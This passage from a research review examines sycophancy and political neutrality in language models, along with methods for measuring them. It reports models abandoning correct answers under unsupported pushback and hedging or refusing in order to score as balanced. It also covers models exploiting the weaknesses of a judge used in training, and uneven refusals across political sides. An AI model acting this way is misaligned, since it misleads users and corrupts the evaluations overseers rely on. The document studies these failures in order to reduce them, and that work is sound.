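If yielding and updating correspond to different directions in a model's activations, developers could try to change one and leave the other alone. Ma and colleagues did this by removing from each direction the part that it shares with the other:

v_y⊥ = v_y − (v_y · v_u / ‖v_u‖²) v_u,

where v_y is the direction for yielding and v_u the direction for updating. The result is at right angles to v_u. They calculated v_u⊥ in the same way and then steered the models by adding multiples of these directions to their activations, without changing any weights.

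A setting counted as selective if yielding didn't rise and both measures of updating improved. Of 36 settings, 5 were selective with the original directions and 10 with the separated ones. In Llama 3.1, one selective setting reduced yielding by 9.4 points and raised the two measures of updating by 4.5 and 1.5 points.

These gains are fragile because the test had only 120 questions, and Llama answered about 53 of them correctly at first. A fall of 9.4 points is therefore five questions, and the gains in updating are three questions and one. With changes this small, some of the many settings would probably look selective by chance. Separation also didn't help every model. In Llama 3.1, the number of selective settings fell from two to one.

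Lee had no success with steering. At one steering strength, Qwen3 4B's rate of abandoning right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but its rate of correcting wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then steered the model to keep its answer only in cases where a classifier predicted that the answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9. Steering selectively would require developers to solve the original problem of knowing which answers are right.

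However, Lee tested steering mainly on models that had to answer at once, and the link between the two behaviours was weaker when models had room to reason. In the experiments that allowed reasoning, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model wrote a reply before giving its final answer. The table shows the results when Lee allowed replies of different lengths.

| Model (MMLU questions) | Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
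|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

If a is the accuracy of the first answers, c is the share of wrong answers corrected after pushback, and k is the share of right answers abandoned, then accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak. Pushback therefore helps when a is less than c/(c + k), and for fixed c and k it helps less as a rises. For Qwen3 4B with long replies, the threshold is 76% and the first answers were 66% accurate, so pushback improved accuracy.

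Lee also trained a classifier on the model's activations just before its reply to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. The same classifier could partly predict which right answers the model would abandon, but only when replies were short. With long replies, it did little better than chance and added nothing to what the model's own confidence already predicted. The activations before the reply were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the reasoning that followed.

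Models that can reason at length might therefore separate unsupported claims from good evidence more easily than the experiments by Shapira and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues suggest. Shapira's team asked models to return only the letter of an option, and Gupta's team asked for a direct answer. However, Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the user's challenge contained no evidence, so the corrections came from rechecking the first answer. Even with long replies, Qwen3 4B changed 11% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

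## Keeping balance from turning into evasion

A model can stay invariant by never taking a stance. If it replies "People see this differently" whether the user suggests Sydney, Canberra or nothing, no framing can change its answer. Always answering "Yes", as the medical model does, is also invariant, but the low accuracy makes the problem obvious. A vague answer is harder to notice because it isn't false. In a test that counts how often a model repeats a user's mistake, "I'm not sure" scores as well as the right answer.

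*Evasive neutrality* is balance that a model achieves by hedging, refusing or listing both sides when it should give a substantive answer. Three examples about compulsory voting show that what counts as substantive depends on the request.

| Request | Substantive reply | Evasive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does compulsory voting raise turnout? | What studies have found, and how strong the evidence is | "Opinions differ on this" |
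| Should voting be compulsory? | The main reasons on each side and the relevant facts, with or without a verdict | "This is a complex issue" |
| Write the best case for compulsory voting. | That case | A list of arguments for and against |

A model should report how compulsory voting affects turnout even if one political side dislikes the answer. It can reasonably decline to say whether voting should be compulsory, as long as it still gives the facts. If a user asks for one side of a debate, perhaps to prepare for it, the model doesn't need to give a balanced summary.

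### What developers want

The main argument for reticence is that one model talks to many people and could push them all in the same direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 935 voters in which short conversations with language models lowered stated support for Donald Trump among about 20% of his supporters. Reticence may also make models more widely trusted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted many of the models to be more neutral, more users trusted their answers.

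In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It argues that a model that favours certain views fails to respect users' independence. One of the character traits it has rewarded in reinforcement learning is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. OpenAI likewise commits to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025).

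But reticence has drawbacks too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* that retreating from a correct answer into uncertainty can deprive people of reliable guidance, especially if they can't check the facts themselves. Hedging can also be partisan. A model that calls one side's claims "complex" but states the other side's without qualification steers the reader without taking a position. Phan and colleagues call this "weaponized nuance" and list it among 38 techniques of covert political bias.

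Both companies accept part of this argument. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to give the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognize. OpenAI's test of political bias measures refusals as well as slanted answers, MediaPost reports. Phan and colleagues reproduce a newer statement of Anthropic's policy, the 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 (the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts). Under this prompt, the model should refuse to argue for a position only in very extreme cases, and should end any argument it does make with opposing views or disputes about the facts. The model may still keep its opinions on current political debates to itself, as a person might at work.

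A model that states a fact one party disputes may look partisan, so rewarding it for being impossible to place politically could discourage accurate answers. Training the model to withhold its views only on value judgements would avoid this, but someone then has to decide which parts of a question are factual.

### Right answers that become uncertain

A model can stop agreeing with a false belief either by giving the right answer or by giving no answer. Liu and colleagues measured both outcomes with 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese search queries. Three Chinese models had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" to a user who stated a wrong belief. A second version of the prompt added an instruction not to agree with the user unless the claim was true. The table shows the percentage of each answer without and with the instruction.

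| Model | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 51.7 → 54.4 | 26.8 → 26.0 | 21.5 → 19.6 |
| Qwen-Plus with reasoning | 56.1 → 63.3 | 41.4 → 33.5 | 2.5 → 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 22.1 → 15.8 | 30.5 → 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 54.8 → 51.6 | 26.9 → 22.8 | 18.3 → 25.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 42.1 → 37.8 | 21.6 → 12.3 | 36.3 → 50.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite with reasoning | 63.0 → 58.5 | 31.1 → 31.5 | 5.9 → 10.0 |

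Without reasoning, Doubao gave 43% fewer wrong answers after the instruction, but it also gave fewer right answers. Of its previously right answers, 20.9% became uncertain, and half of all its answers were now "Uncertain". Counting only wrong answers would therefore overstate the improvement. DeepSeek's share of right answers hardly changed without reasoning, but 21.8% of its right answers became uncertain while other answers became right. Only Qwen became more accurate.

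Some of these shifts may be improvements. If a model guessed correctly with little confidence, "Uncertain" is the more honest answer. The instruction may also have encouraged caution by accident, because it came with a definition of "Uncertain" that the other prompts lacked. Doubao's results support this explanation. Its share of uncertain answers without reasoning rose from 31.8% to 47.3% for users with correct beliefs, about as much as for users who were wrong, so the instruction seems to have made the model more cautious in general.

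Liu and colleagues changed only the prompts, so their results don't show that training has the same effect. Training that only penalizes agreement with a user's mistake would give a model the same incentive to be vague. BCT gives a weaker incentive because it trains the model towards saved answers. But if those answers are evasive, the model will learn to be evasive under every framing.

### Why a balance score is not enough

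Anthropic measures even-handedness with paired prompts that make the same request from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A grading model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the depth, engagement and evidence of the two responses. In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%.

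A model could score 100% on even-handedness by refusing every request. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) reproduces a version of the grading instructions that counts declining both requests in a pair as consistent. Anthropic therefore reports refusal rates separately, which were 3% for Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Opus 4.1 and 9% for Llama 4.

Counting refusals misses polite replies that have no content. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded responses to a sample of 250 prompts. It sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree, while Claude, the other grader, failed such pairs. The two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4, so an evasive model's score can depend heavily on the grader.

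Results from Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, illustrate why even-handedness and refusals need to appear together. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted responses. In one version, they labeled each training prompt with the slant of its response, such as "strong progressive", and labeled the test prompts "unbiased".

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
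|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned with labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The labels made the fine-tuned model more even-handed and less likely to refuse. The original model was the most even-handed but also refused most often. Its 17-point lead over the labelled version can't come entirely from refusals, because at most 8.7% of pairs could be matching refusals.

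### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues designed Political Consistency Training (PCT) to make a model both balanced and helpful. They focus on bias that appears only when someone compares responses. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity, but when given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter, more qualified critique.

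Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Five templates, such as "Argue that capitalism is wrong", combine with the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to give 1,000 pairs of mirrored prompts. A judge model then scores two things:

- *Sentiment Consistency* measures how similarly the model treats the two subjects. The judge reads both responses together and looks for differences in tone, emphasis, caveats and standards of proof.
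- *Helpfulness Consistency* measures how directly and substantively the model does what the user asked. The judge reads each response separately, and the score is the average.

Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency doesn't measure whether a model helps both sides equally. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that partly helps both, so the sentiment judge has to detect the difference.

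#### The reward

Demir and colleagues' reward matching compares rewards across paired prompts, while PCT scores each response on its own. PCT uses two kinds of training prompt based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. About 500 prompts ask for one side, such as "Tell me how good stricter gun control laws are for public safety", and about 500 others are neutral, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi".

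For each neutral prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes two reference answers, called anchors, while playing a covert left-wing activist and a covert right-wing one. A judge then places the model's response on a scale from 1 (like the left anchor) to 5 (like the right anchor). The reward is

r = r_help(h) for a prompt that asks for one side,

r = r_bias(b) × r_sub(s) for a neutral prompt,

where h is the response's helpfulness from 0 to 5, b is its position between the anchors, and s is its substance from 0 to 2. The function r_help rises from −4 for an incoherent response to +2 for the most helpful kind, and is negative for refusals and heavy hedging. The function r_bias is 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. The function r_sub is 0 for a response with no real substance, 1 for fence-sitting and 3 for a substantive response with a genuine conclusion.

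The table shows the reward for a neutral prompt. The numbers in brackets are what the reward would be if the two terms were added instead.

| Position of the response | No substance | Fence-sitting | Genuine conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0 (4) | 4 (5) | 12 (7) |
| Somewhat slanted | 0 (2) | 2 (3) | 6 (5) |
| Strongly slanted | 0 (1) | 1 (2) | 3 (4) |

Multiplying the substance and balance scores gives a response no credit for balance if it has no substance. Moving from a strong slant to the midpoint adds 9 points to a response with a genuine conclusion and none to an empty one. A somewhat slanted response with a conclusion also outscores a balanced but noncommittal one, 6 to 4. If the scores were added instead, those two responses would tie at 5, and an empty but balanced response would earn 4, the same as a substantive response with a strong slant.

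Whether a model should withhold its verdict is debated, and this reward favors giving one. A response that sets out the considerations fairly but leaves the verdict to the user may count as fence-sitting, which would cut its reward from 12 to 4. Anthropic's policy would often prefer that response. The judge accepts qualified conclusions, but developers who want reticence on contested values would have to change the scoring.

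#### How each goal fails alone

A model rewarded only for balance could hedge everything, because a response that says little has little room for slant. One rewarded only for helpfulness could argue for whatever each prompt suggests, using different standards for each side. Phan and colleagues say each reward alone produces its own failure, but they publish no scores for models trained with just one.

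Their tests of existing models show similar trade-offs. Claude 3 Opus had the highest Sentiment Consistency but the lowest helpfulness of the Claude models they tested through the standard developer API. OpenAI's o3 was much more helpful but less balanced.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before PCT | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% |
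| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| o3 | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

PCT greatly improved both scores, while Anthropic's system prompt lowered helpfulness and raised the other score. Helpfulness fell partly because the prompt tells Claude to add opposing views to one-sided arguments, but the judge marks a response down if it discusses those views at length.

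PCT also had an advantage over the other models because its training resembled the test. One of the five test templates has the same form as the training prompts ("Tell me how good…"), and the judges in training and testing shared a list of biases. The judges themselves were different models, Gemini 3.1 Pro in training and GPT-5.5 in the main test, which reduces the risk that the model just learned one judge's preferences. With three other judges, Sentiment Consistency rose from 17.4%–23.1% before PCT to 45.2%–59.8% after.

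#### Effects beyond the training task

Anthropic's paired prompts provide a more independent check, since they are worded very differently from the training prompts. On them, PCT raised Qwen3-14B's even-handedness from 82% to 98% and cut refusals from 4% to zero. The model also mentioned opposing perspectives slightly more often, in 43% of responses, up from 39%. So it did not become even-handed by refusing or by dropping all mention of the other side.

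Another test made the model choose between outcomes for different groups of people, to estimate how many lives in one group it treats as equal to a given number in another. A model that valued the groups equally would have a ratio of 1. The typical departure from equality fell from a factor of about 38 to about 3 for race, and from about 28 to about 5 for political orientation. PCT didn't train on such choices, so its effects reached well beyond tone.

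The method was meant to make the model's rhetoric more consistent, but it also moved the model's policy preferences towards the centre. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between proposals for the US government and compared its choices with simulated preferences of politicians. On the main axis, where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7, Qwen3-14B moved from −8.1 to −5.0.

### When the midpoint is the wrong target

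The midpoint between left-leaning and right-leaning answers can be a reasonable compromise on a question of value, but the best-supported answer to a factual question may lie anywhere between them or outside that range. Suppose the judge places the answer supported by the evidence at 2 on the left-to-right scale. A substantive response there earns 6, while an equally substantive one at the midpoint earns 12. Training would then pull the model away from the evidence, as it would if the evidence supported an answer at 4.

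Mirrored subjects can also differ in how well the evidence supports them. The test pairs veganism with the carnivore diet, for example, and one template asks for evidence that each is good. If better studies support one diet, an accurate model will make a stronger case for it, and the judge may score the difference as bias. Other pairs match different kinds of things, such as gun control, which is a type of policy, and Second Amendment rights, which are constitutional rights.

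Phan and colleagues have a partial reply. They intend PCT to act only on the contested gap between left-leaning and right-leaning framings, and to leave consensus positions alone. They removed scientific and historical topics with no policy dimension from the training data. Their instructions for the anchors forbid incorrect claims, so the midpoint should lie between two selective accounts that contain no false statements. The judges' list of biases also includes false balance, or treating a fringe view as equal to a consensus.

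These precautions should help, but the experiments don't test factual accuracy before and after training. The judge's instructions also conflict when the evidence favours one side, because the judge should recognize false balance as a bias but give the best score to a response halfway between the anchors.

The midpoint also depends on the anchors. If the left anchor is mild and the right anchor is extreme, a response halfway between them will lean right. Phan and colleagues checked whether the anchors in each pair differed clearly and leaned in the intended directions. They judged 97.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's pairs usable, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's, in which the two anchors were often too similar. This check doesn't establish that the two anchors are equally far from a fair account.

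Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is "not necessarily the consensus position". They suggest that developers could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate and recommend policy. This would be a more considered target than the midpoint for questions of value, but an assembly can be wrong about facts. Developers would still need to check factual claims separately and avoid moving well-supported answers towards the centre.

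### What neutral answers can hide

A model that gives balanced answers may still have political leanings. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training, which taught it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Before the training, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". Afterward, it described the proposal neutrally.

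Tam used a classifier trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then measured where 84 prompts fell along this direction. Their spread was 70% smaller in the later version (a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.235).

Tam also broke the activations down into thousands of features and identified five that respond to recognizable partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. All five were inactive in the later version on every prompt. Tam then pushed both versions' activations along two of these features. When pushed along the Biden feature, the earlier version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the later one still described them neutrally. But in previous work, pushing the later version along the whole partisan direction had reversed its stances. Tam concludes that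 alignment training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's ordinary output without removing it, and warns that a conversation that reveals the user's party might reconnect it.

That warning is plausible but untested, since the experiments include no such conversations. A model has to represent partisanship to explain each side's views, so the structure itself isn't evidence of bias. The comparison between versions is imperfect because the classifier was trained on the later version's activations, and its scores have no clear partisan meaning in the earlier one. Llama's alignment training was also not designed to make answers invariant, so PCT or BCT might affect a model differently.

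Open-ended questions can also hide a model's leaning by leaving it room to hedge. Tam suggests that this room to hedge is why open-ended prompts did not show the left-leaning bias found in many earlier studies, which forced models to agree or disagree with political statements. Tam thinks the forced choice may have created the bias, but it is also possible that hedging hides a real preference. Forced choices alone can't settle this, though they do show what a model does when it can't hedge.

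Neutrality can also vary between languages. Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models write about 74,000 passages in 16 languages, arguing for, arguing against or staying neutral on 14 topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a classifier to tell the passages for from those against, then used it to measure where the neutral passages fell between them. Only 12% of the variation in this neutral point was systematic. Language accounted for 62% of that systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12%. Most of the remaining 88% came from the wording of the prompts, and it barely changed when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' output.

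The models hedged more when they argued against something than when they argued for it. The gap averaged 0.43 points on a five-point scale and appeared in all 16 languages, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71. It was largest in English and German and among the smallest in Swahili and Japanese. The models also refused 2.86 times as often when asked for the case against, mostly because of three models.

Some of this extra caution may be justified. The prompts asked for arguments against "medical services", "school systems" and "democratic governance", which few people oppose outright. "For" and "against" also don't correspond neatly to left and right, so the gap doesn't measure partisan bias. But an argument's merits don't depend on the language, and the gap was almost four times as large in some languages as in others. Translation and the judge model's reading of each language may explain part of that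 difference. Phan and colleagues tested PCT on topics from US and Western politics, and it is unknown whether the balance it produces would carry over to other languages.

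## Testing the trained model

An invariance score can't show whether training has made a model accurate, stubborn or evasive. Developers therefore need other measures, with results from before training as a baseline.

### Six measures and three models

Each test question needs a verified answer, a clean prompt, and framed prompts of types not used in training. It also needs two follow-up messages, one that disagrees without giving a reason and one that gives real evidence. The yielding and updating scores below use the same denominators as *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*.

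| Measure | What to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Right answers to clean prompts | All questions |
| Invariance | Questions with the same stance on the clean and framed prompts | All questions |
| Unsupported yielding | Right first answers abandoned after disagreement without evidence | Right first answers |
| Warranted updating | Wrong first answers corrected after evidence | Wrong first answers |
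| Persistent errors | The original model's wrong answers that the trained model repeats | The original model's wrong answers |
| Non-answers | Hedges, refusals and two-sided lists in reply to clean prompts | All questions |

Suppose developers train three copies of a model in different ways and test them on 1,000 factual questions. Each copy takes the same stance on the clean and framed prompts for 950 of the questions.

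| | Before training | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong and non-answers | 700, 300, 0 | 850, 130, 20 | 700, 290, 10 | 400, 50, 550 |
| Clean accuracy | 70% | 85% | 70% | 40% |
| Invariance | 700/1,000 = 70% | 950/1,000 = 95% | 950/1,000 = 95% | 950/1,000 = 95% |
| Unsupported yielding | 210/700 = 30% | 34/850 = 4% | 14/700 = 2% | 12/400 = 3% |
| Warranted updating | 210/300 = 70% | 104/130 = 80% | 29/290 = 10% | 25/50 = 50% |
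| Persistent errors | – | 120/300 = 40% | 285/300 = 95% | 45/300 = 15% |
| Non-answers | 0% | 2% | 1% | 55% |

Model A is accurate and responsive to evidence. Model B is stubborn, with a low rate of warranted updating and a high rate of persistent errors. But it also has the lowest rate of yielding, and its clean accuracy hasn't changed, so a test of only those two measures and invariance would make the training look successful.

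Model C is evasive. It has few persistent errors because it does not answer most of the questions the original model got wrong. When it does answer, it is right on 400 of 450 questions (89%), compared with 850 of 980 (87%) for Model A. Its evasiveness is visible in its 550 non-answers and its 40% accuracy over all 1,000 questions. Some non-answers are honest admissions of ignorance, but Model C fails to answer at least 295 questions that the original model got right.

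For questions of value, developers can use measures of sentiment and helpfulness like the ones for Political Consistency Training, and test the factual claims separately.

### What a flip rate hides

Many studies of sycophancy report a single flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes when a user disagrees. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that this number mixes how far a claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. They separate the two with the probabilities of the model's own answer a and the suggested answer x:

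gap = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion.

The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested answer 0.30, which is a gap of 0.7. A second model gives them 0.95 and 0.01, which is a gap of 4.6. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but only narrows the second model's gap to 2.6, even though the suggestion influenced both models equally. A larger gap makes an answer harder to change whether it is right or wrong.

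Yao and colleagues measured 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to released assistants. Later training widened the gap between a model's answer and its second choice by a factor of about 2 to 20, while accuracy on three of the four datasets changed by only a few points. When the question included the user's claim, the released models changed their answers less often than the base models, even though the claim shifted their preferences between answers at least as much.

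The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues divided the questions into five groups by gap to compare models at equal firmness. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", released models abandoned 6% to 52% of the right answers in their firmest group, while the base models abandoned almost none. When the user named another option, most released models switched from firm answers nearly as often as from loose ones. Qwen2.5 was an exception and switched from about a quarter of its firmest answers. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

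De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) reached a similar conclusion about firmness with 56 open models in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. Instruction tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same questions. The right answer's lead grew by 1.1 standard deviations, relative to the variation in each model's gaps, but sensitivity to pressure did not reliably change.

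Invariance training could lower a flip rate in the same way, by making the saved answers firmer. Developers can check this by comparing the gap and the push before and after training. If the gap has grown and the push hasn't fallen, the model has become more confident but gives the user's claim at least as much weight as before.

A flip rate also depends on how the user disagrees. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models on moral questions and measured how much more often a model changed its verdict with a line of pushback than without it.

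| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User says the answer isn't right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38 points | +5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13 points | +22 points |

Across ten of the models, susceptibility to opposing opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to plain disputes (average rank correlation −0.01). A training method could therefore look successful when tested with one kind of pushback but fail with the other.

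### Who was right at first?

A single flip rate counts corrections and new mistakes alike. Suppose two models each start with 200 right and 200 wrong answers, and each changes 100 answers after pushback, a flip rate of 25%. If the first model corrects 80 wrong answers and abandons 20 right ones, its accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. If the second corrects only 20 wrong answers and abandons 80 right ones, its accuracy falls from 50% to 35%.

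Huang and Zhang found this kind of contrast on arithmetic problems. When a user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It usually redid the calculation before changing its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually changed its answer without visibly recalculating.

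The results should therefore show separately what happens in each of these four cases:

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right at first** | The model should keep its answer. A change suggests that it opposes users. | The model should keep its answer unless the user supplies good evidence. |
| **Model wrong at first** | The model should correct itself if the user supplies good evidence. | The model should not replace its error with the user's. |

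Developers should also record what support the user gave. Shapira and colleagues argue that the evidence available at the time determines whether an update is warranted, because an unsupported claim may happen to be true and credible evidence may point to a wrong answer. A test of updating should therefore include some irrelevant or poorly argued notes, so that a model can't score well by accepting every note.

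*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter to split results by whether the model's initial answer was correct. The study gave 13 models 200 engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. Each model first attempted the problems alone. In separate conversations, a student presented a correct solution and insisted that it was wrong, citing friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages for two of the models.

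| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem, confirmed the student's work | 137 | 104 |
| Solved the problem, rejected the student's work | 47 | 26 |
| Failed the problem, confirmed the student's work | 4 | 42 |
| Failed the problem, rejected the student's work | 12 | 28 |
| Confirmed overall | 141/200 = 70.5% | 146/200 = 73.0% |
| Rejected when the model could solve the problem | 47/184 = 25.5% | 26/130 = 20.0% |

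Gemini and MiniMax have similar overall scores, but 47 of Gemini's 59 rejections were on problems it could solve, compared with 26 of MiniMax's 54. Inability to solve the problem therefore explains less of Gemini's result. Across all 13 models, the rejection rate on solved problems ranged from 1.6% to 50.0%.

This design covers only part of the four-way table, because the insistent student was always wrong. Students who submitted flawed work only asked whether it was correct. Models identified the faulty step in at least 90% of these cases. However, in one of the two sets the error was always in step 1, so a model that always chose step 1 would have scored 100% on that set. A complete test would have students doubt both correct and flawed work, with errors in varied places.

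Apostolakis and colleagues also point out that they never asked the models a neutral question about correct work. Some of the 47 rejections may therefore reflect a general tendency to find fault. Some may also be due to chance, because each model had only one attempt per problem. Huang and Zhang control for both by replaying the same conversation without the line of pushback. Even without pushback, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on the longest calculations.

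Lucky guesses also complicate testing, because a model has little reason to defend an answer it guessed. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) estimate in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* that guesses made up about 12% of right answers on MMLU and as many as 57% on GPQA, a harder science test. Asking each clean question several times helps identify these guesses.

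Hussain and Nielbo used separate sets of questions to measure how well 23 models resisted wrong answers from other models and how often they accepted right ones. The strongest published remedy they tested raised resistance by 7.9 points on MMLU but lowered acceptance by 15.3.

### Choosing prompts and answer formats

The test should use whole types of framing that the model did not see in training, since new wordings of a familiar type are an easier test. If training used opinions stated before the question, the test could use leading questions, false presuppositions, opinions at the end of the prompt, and objections after the model has answered. Gupta and colleagues moved suggestions to the end and found that position alone can matter a great deal.

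Each type of pushback also needs several wordings. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*) had previously found that emotional pushback made a small Llama model abandon right answers far more often than simple doubt did, but the difference disappeared when they used five wordings of each.

Training can also change which questions a model yields on without changing its average score. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through training and found that models with similar average yielding could yield on different questions. For one 70-billion-parameter model, they used an earlier version to predict which questions the final version would yield on most. These predictions were 90% correct, compared with 50% when they used a related model trained differently. Developers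 can use the previous version to choose which questions to inspect closely, but they should still run the full test, because invariance training may create new weaknesses.

Tests need free-text as well as multiple-choice answers, partly to catch hedging and partly because the format can change which models look sycophantic. Huang and Zhang compared rankings of how models responded when users disputed an answer, and found correlations of only 0.30 to 0.63 between free-text, yes/no and forced-choice formats. Pressure also tended to make models say "no", whether the question was "Was this wrong?" or "Was this acceptable?", so yes/no tests should ask each question both ways.

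Developers should record the model's confidence as well as its final answer. A framing can lower the probability of a right answer from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the answer, and evidence can do the same to a wrong answer. A test that records only final answers would miss both of these large effects. If the model's probabilities aren't available, developers can ask the same question 20 times and count how often each answer appears.

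They should then compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, since training may make it more confident in its old errors. However, De Marez and colleagues suggest that training to reduce overconfidence could make a model yield more, because it narrows the margin by which the model favors its answers, both right and wrong.

### Choosing and checking a judge

Free-text answers need a judge, usually another language model. If the same judge scored answers during training, the trained model may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and the test won't reveal this. In one experiment in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o provided both the training reward and the score on one of the tests. The paper also warns that weaker judges may accept long wrong answers as correct, which rewards the model for writing them.

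A judge from another model family reduces this risk but can have biases of its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges of code give too much credit for tidy structure and helpful comments, and overlook serious defects. A judge might similarly overrate a well-organized reply that never answers the question. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, recommends hiding the experimental condition from the judge, randomizing the order of answers, and having people check a sample from every category.

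Aamir and Bin Adil checked 200 of their judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 81%. The judge marked 14 right answers as wrong and 6 wrong answers as right, so it probably overstated how often models gave in. Answers that a model seemed to withdraw also needed a separate check. At least half of these apparent withdrawals were objections to the pushback itself, such as a model pointing out that it has no friends who could disagree.

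Withdrawn answers need their own category, since counting them as flips can reverse a result. A small Qwen model gave wrong answers to 37 questions only after simple doubt, and to 15 only after emotional pushback. When Aamir and Bin Adil also counted withdrawals, emotional pushback looked more harmful than simple doubt, although that difference could have been due to chance.

If people have measured a judge's mistakes, developers can correct the rate it reports:

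true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose a judge detects 90% of non-answers but also flags 5% of real answers. If it flags 14% of all replies, the corrected rate of non-answers is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 11%.

### How many questions are enough?

For a rate p measured on n independent questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

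p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

n is the denominator of the measure being reported. Although the test had 1,000 questions, Model A made only 130 errors, so the margin on its 80% rate of warranted updating is 7 points either way. Model C made only 50 errors, so its margin is 14 points.

Developers can calculate in advance how large a test they need. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, uses a standard approximation for this. A test with separate questions for each model would need about 290 wrong first answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in warranted updating from 80% to 70%. A model that gets 13% of questions wrong would need to answer about 2,200 questions to produce that many. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,100 wrong first answers from each model. It is therefore worth including many difficult questions.

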